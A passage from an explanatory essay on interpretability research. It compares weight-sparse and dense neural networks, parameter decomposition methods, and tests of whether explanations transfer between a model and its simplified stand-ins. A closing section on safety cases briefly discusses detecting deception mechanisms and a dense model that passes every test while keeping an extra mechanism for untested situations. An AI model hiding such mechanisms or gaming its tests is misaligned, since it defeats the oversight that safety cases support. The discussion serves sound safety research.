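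Five of the six weights in v₁, v₂ and v₃ are nonzero, so this network is dense. We can make it sparser by replacing them with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which have only three nonzero weights. This version also recovers any single feature perfectly, and fails only when the first two features occur together. The absolute values of its weights add to 3, compared with 3.73 before. When each feature is present 1% of the time, the expected squared error rises by only about 0.00005, so an L1 penalty with λ = 0.0001 is enough to favour the sparser version.

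But the sparser version still has superposition, because its first unit is positive for one feature and negative for another. So an L1 penalty can remove half the weights of a small network without giving each feature its own unit. We have to add a unit to get the clean three-unit network.

### Interference weights

The number −0.5 in the example acts like a connection from one feature to the output for another. The task doesn't require this connection, and the three-unit network doesn't have it. Interpretability researchers use the term virtual weight for the direct effect of one feature on another through a shared layer. We get it by multiplying the weights that write the first feature by the weights that read the second. An interference weight is a virtual weight that exists only because features share space.

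If we could identify all the interference weights in a dense network and set them to zero, we might recover the larger sparse network. In the example, we would keep the three wanted connections and set the six interference weights of −0.5 to zero. No choice of weights in the two-unit network can achieve this, because three independent connections need three dimensions, so the resulting network must be larger.

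Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, tried this at Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP's output from a larger set of rarely active features. They then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million weights, over 100 times the original number. The expanded model reproduces the original exactly if we add back the transcoder's errors.

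This transformer can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to a next token favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the model override its effect. This is a clear case of an interference weight in a trained language model, and it shows that the largest connections don't always matter most.

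Turner and colleagues scored the weights in two ways. A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much its removal changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to a next token, effectiveness is

½ · w² · (average of s²p(1 − p)),

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045, while a weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08. The larger weight matters almost 18,000 times less.

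Sorting the connections from "IN" by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place and "utions" far down the list. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Further down the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Measuring helpfulness directly would separate them, but doing so for every weight would take too much computation, even in a model this small.

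They then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss, which was originally 3.38 nats.

| Virtual weights kept | Number of weights | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.070 |

With 15% of its weights left, the expanded model still has 17 times as many nonzero weights as the original transformer. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number, hurt performance badly.

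A better score might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, nearly half lowered the loss on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total benefit. Keeping 99% would require 13.6%, or about 45 million. Both estimates assume that the effects of removing weights are additive, which may not be true when so many are removed at once.

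They therefore did not recover a sparse model, and they suspect that their choice of features is the reason. A network can be dense when described with one set of features and sparse with another. For instance, a rule about which kinds of token can end a word needs few connections if there is a feature for each kind, and many if every token has its own. Their explanation could be right, but the result would look the same if the transformer had no sparse counterpart. The transformer's loss was also still falling when training stopped, so some of the harmful weights may be mistakes that longer training would have corrected, rather than an effect of sharing space.

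If a larger sparse counterpart exists, the L1 claim is wrong about its size. Even by the most optimistic estimate, the counterpart would have 8 million weights, more than the original transformer has, so no penalty on that transformer's weights could produce it. Training would have to start from a wider network. Gao and colleagues' results under an L0 constraint are consistent with this, since their models improved when they became wider without gaining nonzero weights.

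### Splitting dense weights into parts

We may not have to build the larger network to study its mechanisms. Parameter decomposition writes a dense network's own weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. The matrix that writes the three features into two dimensions, for example, is the sum of three matrices with one nonzero column each:

| | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
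|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

When only the first feature is present, deleting the other two columns doesn't change the output after the ReLU. The three parts match the three connections of the larger network. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into simple parts, would give at most two parts because the matrix has only two rows.

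*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), a method that looks for such parts. Its training has three aims.

1. The parts must add up to the original weights.
2. A few parts must be enough for each input. The method uses gradients to estimate which parts matter most, keeps the top k, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
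3. Each part must be simple, so a penalty discourages parts that involve more directions or layers than they need.

APD has two practical problems. Each part takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings, including k, which researchers would have to guess. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both with a method called SPD. Each of its parts belongs to a single weight matrix, where it reads one direction and writes to another. Instead of fixing k, SPD trains small networks to predict the causal importance g of each part for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then multiplies every part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A part can therefore have an importance of zero only if we can remove any fraction of it without changing the output. A penalty on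 the sum of gᵖ pushes the importances down. With p = 1 this would be an L1 penalty on how many parts an input uses, rather than on the size of the weights.

Both methods were tested on toy networks like the one above, with 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10. In these networks, we know that each part should match one column of the weight matrix. The table shows how closely the parts matched the columns in direction and length, with 1 being a perfect match.

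| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, 5 features | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Length, 5 features | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| Direction, 40 features | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Length, 40 features | 0.935 | 1.010 |

A harder test used a network that computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. Both methods split the matrix that leads into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the matrix that leads out into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as a single mechanism with 50 dimensions. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. But they had not known the right answer in advance, so the number of mechanisms we find can depend on the method even in a toy network.

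### Parts of a real language model

The 2026 successor to SPD is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues used on the four-layer language model where an adversary broke small circuits. During training, the adversary also searches for harmful ways to remove supposedly unimportant parts. VPD adds a penalty on parts used on many inputs, because one part can combine several mechanisms that are never needed together. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a part had one role when its input was strongly positive and an unrelated role when it was strongly negative. The shared unit in the sparser toy network has the same problem.

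VPD could use up to 38,912 parts across the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. It used 9,972 in total, and an average of 205 at each position in a text. In further runs with limits from half to four times as large, the number of parts used hardly changed. This is reassuring, because transcoders use more features whenever their limit is raised, which makes it hard to tell how many features the model has.

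The number of parts VPD used is also some evidence against a much larger hidden network. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so ordinary matrix methods could describe them all exactly with 18,432 rank-one parts. If the matrices contained far more mechanisms than dimensions, we would expect VPD to need more parts than that, but it used about half as many. There could still be more mechanisms than parts if some parts combine several mechanisms or if VPD missed some.

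It probably missed some, because the model predicts text less well when it uses only the parts VPD marks as important. The table's last column shows how far through its original training the model had the same loss.

| Parts in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

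An adversary can do much more damage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst way to remove unimportant parts, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition has to survive every attack, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. Until they do, it is unclear whether we can combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model.

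To test whether the parts are useful, the researchers hand-edited one that is active at the start of emoticons. They changed its output so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", as in a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. They had also picked this behaviour because a few parts seemed to handle it and nothing else.

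VPD doesn't need a separate sparse network, although it trains an extra transformer to predict which parts are important. It finds a different kind of sparsity from an L1 penalty, which removes a connection for every input. In VPD, the important parts change from one word to the next, and a single part can have nonzero weights throughout its matrix. If a dense model uses most of its weights at one time or another, an L1 penalty may be able to remove only a few of them without hurting performance, even though each prediction depends on a small share of the parts.

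Most of the attention parts are also spread over several heads, the units we would normally compare. One pair, for example, directs attention to recent tokens in many heads of the same layer. We could easily miss this mechanism if we looked for it by matching heads in a sparse network with heads in the dense one.

### Factoring the weights instead

A VPD part can be connected to everything in the layers before and after it. Yan and colleagues' Sparse Weight Decomposition limits the number of connections as well. It chooses two sparse factors, A and B, to minimise the average of

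‖hW − hAB‖²

over typical activations h, where W is the original matrix. An L0 constraint limits the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Finding the best solution is computationally intractable, so the method improves A and B in turn.

In GPT-2, an MLP's output matrix has 2.36 million weights. In their main comparison, Yan and colleagues allowed the two factors half that many nonzero entries in total. A transcoder and a variant of VPD needed more than 100 times as much data as the factorization and had larger circuits at equal fidelity.

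Two exact but dense factorisations of the same matrix needed more connections than the sparse one to have the same effect on a task, so the saving doesn't come from factoring alone. Part of this result is true by construction, because a unit in a dense factorisation has about 3,840 connections. If the sparse one has about 770 units per matrix, as in one of the paper's analyses, each unit has about 1,500 connections on average, which is still too many to read at a glance.

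The most direct comparison with a separately trained sparse network comes from replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2.

| Model | Nonzero weights in these matrices | Tokens used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 26.8 million | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, nonzero entries retrained | 26.8 million | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 26.8 million | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

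So we can turn GPT-2 into a model with about a third as many weights in these matrices. This model predicts text as well as a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of weights. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch hardly reduced its performance, or even improved it, so that circuit can't have been necessary for the task.

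These results are fairly good support for the idea that a dense network has a sparse counterpart of about the same size. But the model was retrained to predict text correctly, not to agree with GPT-2, so it may reach the same loss by different means. The factors also aren't unique. Yan and colleagues tried a version that ignores activations and makes AB as close as possible to W. When the factors had a quarter as many nonzero entries as W, this version came closer to the original weights, with an error of 37% compared with 42%, but it predicted text less well. It's therefore unclear whether either set of factors reflects the structure of the original matrix.

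The L1 claim could fail here even if the sparse structure is real. Two sparse factors can have a completely dense product, as in the earlier example of 100 inputs that affect 100 outputs only through their sum. A penalty on the weights of W would apply to all of these connections and might remove many of them. An L1 penalty on A and B would be a better way to look for the sparse structure, but these experiments used only the L0 constraint.

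### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

All these methods assume that a dense model's own neurons are poor units for explaining it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits that Llama 3.1 8B, a dense language model, uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and set each neuron outside the circuit to its average activation.

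About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. A sparse autoencoder's features gave circuits of about the same size. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier studies had found neurons much less suitable. First, many of those studies used the MLP's output, where the last matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Unlike the neurons, that output could be rotated, so its coordinates have no special meaning, and using it made circuits about 100 times larger. Second, a common method for estimating a neuron's effect is unreliable in deep models. A better method closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

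Arora and colleagues also traced how the model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons and picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the group for the concept of a state did not affect the top answer. Another team had found the same six groups in a different language model, using features from a specially trained replacement network. At this level of detail, the algorithm seems to be visible in both models, and Arora and colleagues found it without training a replacement network.

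This doesn't refute superposition. The 200 neurons may have other functions in other texts, and a circuit for one task can be small even if every neuron in it is also used for other tasks. The circuits could also leave out neurons that matter. Arora and colleagues set all the other neurons to their averages at once, and circuits that pass this kind of test can fail when an adversary chooses what to remove.

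The connections between the neurons are far less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues removed connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference. Gao and colleagues' sparse circuit for closing a string has nine connections. We may therefore not need a sparse counterpart to find the important neurons in a dense model, but still want one to understand how those neurons work together.

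## When an explanation of the sparse network holds for the dense one

An explanation of a sparse network also holds for a dense one if both networks respond in the same way to the same changes. This test comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when one system is a simplified description of another. It is more general than matching the two networks part by part, which is rarely possible. Matching only their outputs would not show that the explanation holds for both.

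### The transfer condition

The test needs two translations. One, τ, turns the dense network's activations into activations of the sparse network. The other, ω, turns a change to the dense network, such as setting a neuron to zero, into a change to the sparse one. Write D(i) for the dense network's activations after a change i, and S(j) for the sparse network's activations after a change j. Applied to these two networks, the condition given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, is

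τ(D(i)) = S(ω(i))

for every change i that ω covers. We should get the same result whether we change the dense network and then translate its activations, or translate the change and make it in the sparse network. Giving a network an input also counts as a change, because it sets the input neurons. The translation can reorder neurons or undo a rotation, so neither of these differences stops an explanation from carrying over.

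Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a small network that takes two pairs of shapes as input. It should output "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, we give it two triangles followed by a triangle and a square. Only the first pair matches, so it outputs "no". We then keep the input the same but replace the activations that store the first pair's result with those from an input whose first pair doesn't match. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now output "yes".

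This kind of replacement is an interchange intervention. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs, but there are 6,561 ways to pair an input with a second one that supplies the first verdict, so the test is much stricter than a comparison of outputs. If the replacement always comes from the input being tested, nothing changes and the test only compares outputs.

Trained networks will hardly ever meet the condition exactly. To define an approximate version, we have to choose how to measure the distance between two sets of activations, which changes to test and how often, how to summarise the errors, and how much error to accept. These choices matter because, for example, an average error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.01 on every change, or an error of 10 on one change in a thousand and no error on the rest.

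Exact relations of this kind can be chained. If an algorithm describes the sparse network and the sparse network describes the dense one, then the algorithm describes the dense one, provided the tests cover the same changes. With approximate relations, the errors add up. Let ε₁ be the largest error between the two networks and ε₂ the largest error between the sparse network and its explanation. If translating the sparse network's activations into the terms of the explanation multiplies distances by at most L, the explanation's error for the dense network is at most

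Lε₁ + ε₂.

A perfect translation makes ε₁ zero but doesn't change ε₂. For example, Drori's shortcut circuits failed on sentences about two people of the same gender, and even a perfect translation would have carried that mistake over to a dense network.

### Two inputs that always agree

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are equal in every training example, and it has to output their shared value. Under an L0 constraint that allows one nonzero weight, it can output x₁. Gradient descent from zero without a penalty gives the inputs equal weights, so the dense network outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2. An L1 penalty would not favour either solution, since the weights add up to 1 in both.

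| x₁ | x₂ | Sparse output | Dense output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The explanation "the output follows x₁" fits both networks perfectly on the training data, but is false of the dense network whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. The error is |x₁ − x₂|/2, so the explanation holds to within 0.05 as long as the inputs differ by no more than 0.1.

Interchange interventions wouldn't reveal the problem if we took all the activations from training examples. Suppose each network stores its answer in a hidden unit before passing it on. Copying that unit's value from one training example to another would then have the same effect in both networks. We also have to test the networks on inputs that break the pattern in the training data.

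The vaguer explanation "the output is a weighted average of the inputs" is true of both networks on every input, but it leaves out how much each input counts.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Gaps like this also occur in trained transformers. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They then simplified the attention in the second layer, as researchers often do to understand a model, and compared each simplified model with its original.

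One simplified model kept only the few directions in which the queries and keys varied most across a sample of training sequences. With four of the 32 directions kept, it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The discarded directions had mattered little in training but were necessary for the more general skill. The simplified model seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions.

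Another version made attention sparse, so that each token attended only to the token with the highest score. This model matched the original on unfamiliar patterns too, but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. Someone who studied it would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting. A simplified model can therefore make the original look either less or more capable than it is.

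Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that predicted the next character of Java code. The simplified models agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was especially large when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a difference.

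These models had dense weights, and each simplified model came directly from its original. There seems to be no similar experiment on a weight-sparse language model and a separately trained dense one. I expect larger gaps there, because networks trained separately can more easily come to rely on different patterns in the data.

Ordinary language models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and measured how much each model's answer shifted. For a typical pair, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's, but the shifts in one model's answers accounted for only 45% of the variation in the other's shifts.

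Part of this difference arises because models can agree on the right answers without agreeing in finer detail. When Chlenski and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered correctly, the models sometimes agreed more closely on the effects of removing sentences than on levels of confidence. Their results are still a useful baseline for sparse networks, because we can't attribute a disagreement to sparsity if it is just as large between two ordinary models.

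### A two-step circuit rewritten as one step

A cross-layer transcoder replaces every MLP layer in the network, unlike the transcoders in the previous section, which replace one at a time. Each of its features can write to its own layer and all later ones. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits, so they need the circuits to be true of the original network. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that the circuits can be wrong even when the transcoder reproduces the original perfectly.

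The proof uses a small network with weights set by hand, so its real mechanism is known. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

1. The first layer has two neurons for each pair of inputs. For a and b, one computes ReLU(a − b − 1) and the other swaps a and b, so one of the two is active if a and b differ. The other two neurons do the same for c and d.
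2. A neuron in the second layer adds up these four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It is active only if both pairs differ.

After training on all 16 possible inputs, the cross-layer transcoder had no active features in its second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly. We can imitate this with four units such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), one for each combination that should give a positive answer. The table compares this one-step version with the original.

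| Test | Two-step original | One-step version |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 training inputs | Always right | Always right |
| Both pairs differ, but we set the stored result for a and b to zero | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1.5, b = −1.5, c = d = 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the original's answer changes because it depends on the stored result. The one-step version never uses that result, so its answer stays the same. The transfer condition fails even though the input was in both networks' training data. In the last row, the input is unfamiliar, and the outputs differ without any change inside the networks.

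The transcoder's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends mainly on how many features are active, so an early feature that is already active can write to later layers with little added penalty. In a common form of the penalty, a feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers is penalized three times as much as a feature that writes to one, while nine separate features would be penalized nine times as much.

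The evidence of the same problem in real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders for single layers did not. The two kinds also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a dense language model, completes a phrase from a standard software licence with the word "sell".

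The single-layer transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new lists and on none of 20 other texts. Suppressing them made the model choose "selling" instead. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its circuit suggested that the model had memorised the licence. Nobody knows the model's full mechanism, so the cross-layer account could still be right, but the suppression experiment counts against it.

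Other checks on a stand-in can miss such errors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a replacement model can match the original exactly on a given prompt because extra error terms supply whatever the transcoders missed. That match is guaranteed, so it isn't evidence that the circuit is right. Low error in each layer isn't enough either. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), transcoders reproduced the outputs of MLP layers about as accurately as reduced sets of the original neurons did, but the complete models built from transcoders were much worse at matching the original's predictions.

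A constraint on weights may encourage different mistakes than the sparse activations of cross-layer transcoders do. In this toy example, the units of the two-step network need 12 incoming weights and those of the one-step version need 16, so a tight enough L0 constraint on weights would favour the true mechanism. Gao and colleagues' bridges should also discourage skipped steps. If the sparse model computed something several layers too early, an encoder would have to compute it from dense activations that don't yet contain it. A sparse network trained only to match a dense network's outputs would lack this safeguard.

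### What each correspondence would let us carry over

A correspondence that doesn't meet the transfer condition can still be useful, as long as we draw only the conclusions about the dense network that it supports. These conclusions are quite different for each of the five senses of correspondence.

| Established correspondence | What carries over |
|---|---|
| Same outputs | Nothing about the mechanism, though we can predict answers on the kinds of input tested |
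| Low-loss path | Nothing if the path is curved, and at most a hypothesis if it is straight |
| Same components in use | A hypothesis about what each shared component does |
| Same algorithm in different components | The full explanation, in as much detail as the tests covered, and a list of motifs to look for on other tasks |
| Translatable activations | A hypothesis, or the full explanation if the transfer condition holds for every step it mentions |

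When a sparse and a dense network share components, an explanation of one is only a hypothesis about the other, because the two networks can use the same component differently. Similar attention patterns are also weak evidence that the explanation carries over. Five of Chlenski and colleagues' models attended to sentences in very similar ways, but one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how much removing a sentence affected another model's answer.

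When activations can be translated between the sparse and dense networks, our confidence that an explanation holds for the dense one depends mainly on how many of its steps we have tested there. The bridge experiment on quotation marks tested only one variable in the explanation, so the rest of the circuit is still a hypothesis about the dense network.

### Model organisms and safety cases

Gao and colleagues want to build a series of readable models and use the circuit motifs in them to decide what to look for in the most capable dense models. They call the readable models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study partly to learn about other species.

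*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the same comparison to warn that an explanation found in a replacement model is first of all about that model, just as a finding in mice is first of all about mice. This isn't a serious objection to a list of motifs, because we would check each motif in the dense model before believing it was there, so a bad list would waste time but wouldn't have to mislead anyone.

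Training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, would save computation, but a stronger reason to do it is that training on general text barely penalises mismatches in rare behaviour. Suppose one training text in 100,000 could prompt a model to deceive, and on those texts the sparse model's predictions differ from the dense model's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 2. This difference adds only 0.00002 to the average loss, so training would do little to correct it. If one text in ten were of this kind, the difference would add 0.2.

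Gao and colleagues suggest using these narrow models in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. This requires much more than listing motifs does. If we find a mechanism for deception in the sparse model, we can look for it in the dense one, but the dense model may have such a mechanism even if we find none in the sparse model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about readable stand-ins in general.

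Barez and colleagues suggest using interchange interventions both to check stand-ins and to train them. For bridged models, this would mean adding the transfer condition to the training loss. We would then need to test the result on other interventions and kinds of text, since a model can learn to pass the tests it trains on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a proxy justifies a stronger conclusion only if we can rule out other mechanisms that would also have succeeded. A safety case would have to rule out the possibility that the dense model behaves like the sparse one in every test but has an extra mechanism for situations nobody tested.

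### Should we train networks to be readable?

Some researchers doubt that training for interpretability can reveal how ordinary networks work. They think the world divides naturally into certain concepts, and that networks learn these concepts because they are useful for prediction. Adding a sparsity constraint means guessing in advance what the concepts look like.

The world may well be sparse in some sense, but we still wouldn't know whether to constrain weights or activations, or whether to use an L1 penalty. If we guess wrong, we get a confusing network and little information about what to try next. These critics give random forests as an example. Each decision tree in a forest is readable on its own, but a whole forest turned out to be about as hard to interpret as a neural network.

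A person who had trained a DNA model to be readable was similarly surprised. They had hoped to find one neuron for each of two known DNA patterns, but found groups of neurons that each responded to a single position in a pattern. The model had learned both patterns without needing a dedicated neuron for either.

A researcher who works on weight-sparse transformers replied that an assumption doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. Sparse autoencoders assume only that features are rarely active, and this crude assumption gives more meaningful units than a network's own neurons. Requiring sparse connections as well made circuits much simpler. On this view, we can add constraints one at a time and see whether each one makes networks easier to understand. A post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes training new models from scratch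 as a drawback of the method, but one worth accepting because the circuits are so clean.

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition was less convinced. They didn't believe that sparse weights match the natural parts of a network, so they hadn't tried the method themselves. They still thought it was worth trying and that the results might be better than they had predicted.

Simpler circuits show that a constraint has made a network more readable, but they don't show that dense networks work the same way. Another participant in the debate proposed looking at performance, because a constraint should hurt a network only if it interferes with the right concepts, and might even help if it fits them. The large amount of computation that sparse training needs would then count against sparse weights. This evidence is weak, though, because some of that computation is due to hardware designed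 for dense networks and code that nobody has tried hard to optimise.

The critics' own view gives some reason to expect sparse and dense networks to correspond. If the world's structure leads networks to the same concepts, a sparse network should learn them too, unless the sparsity constraint prevents it. We can use a particular sparse network without settling whether the correspondence holds in general, because we can test the transfer condition on one pair of networks and one task at a time.

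Draye and colleagues' work suggests that people could use their sparse-attention version of a language model in place of the original, if it is good enough. An explanation would then only have to be true of the sparse version.

This would work only if companies replaced the original with the new version. They would also have to repeat any safety tests they ran on the original, since the results might not apply to the new version. Because the procedure leaves the weights dense, it would clarify how information moves between tokens but would not make the MLP layers easier to read.
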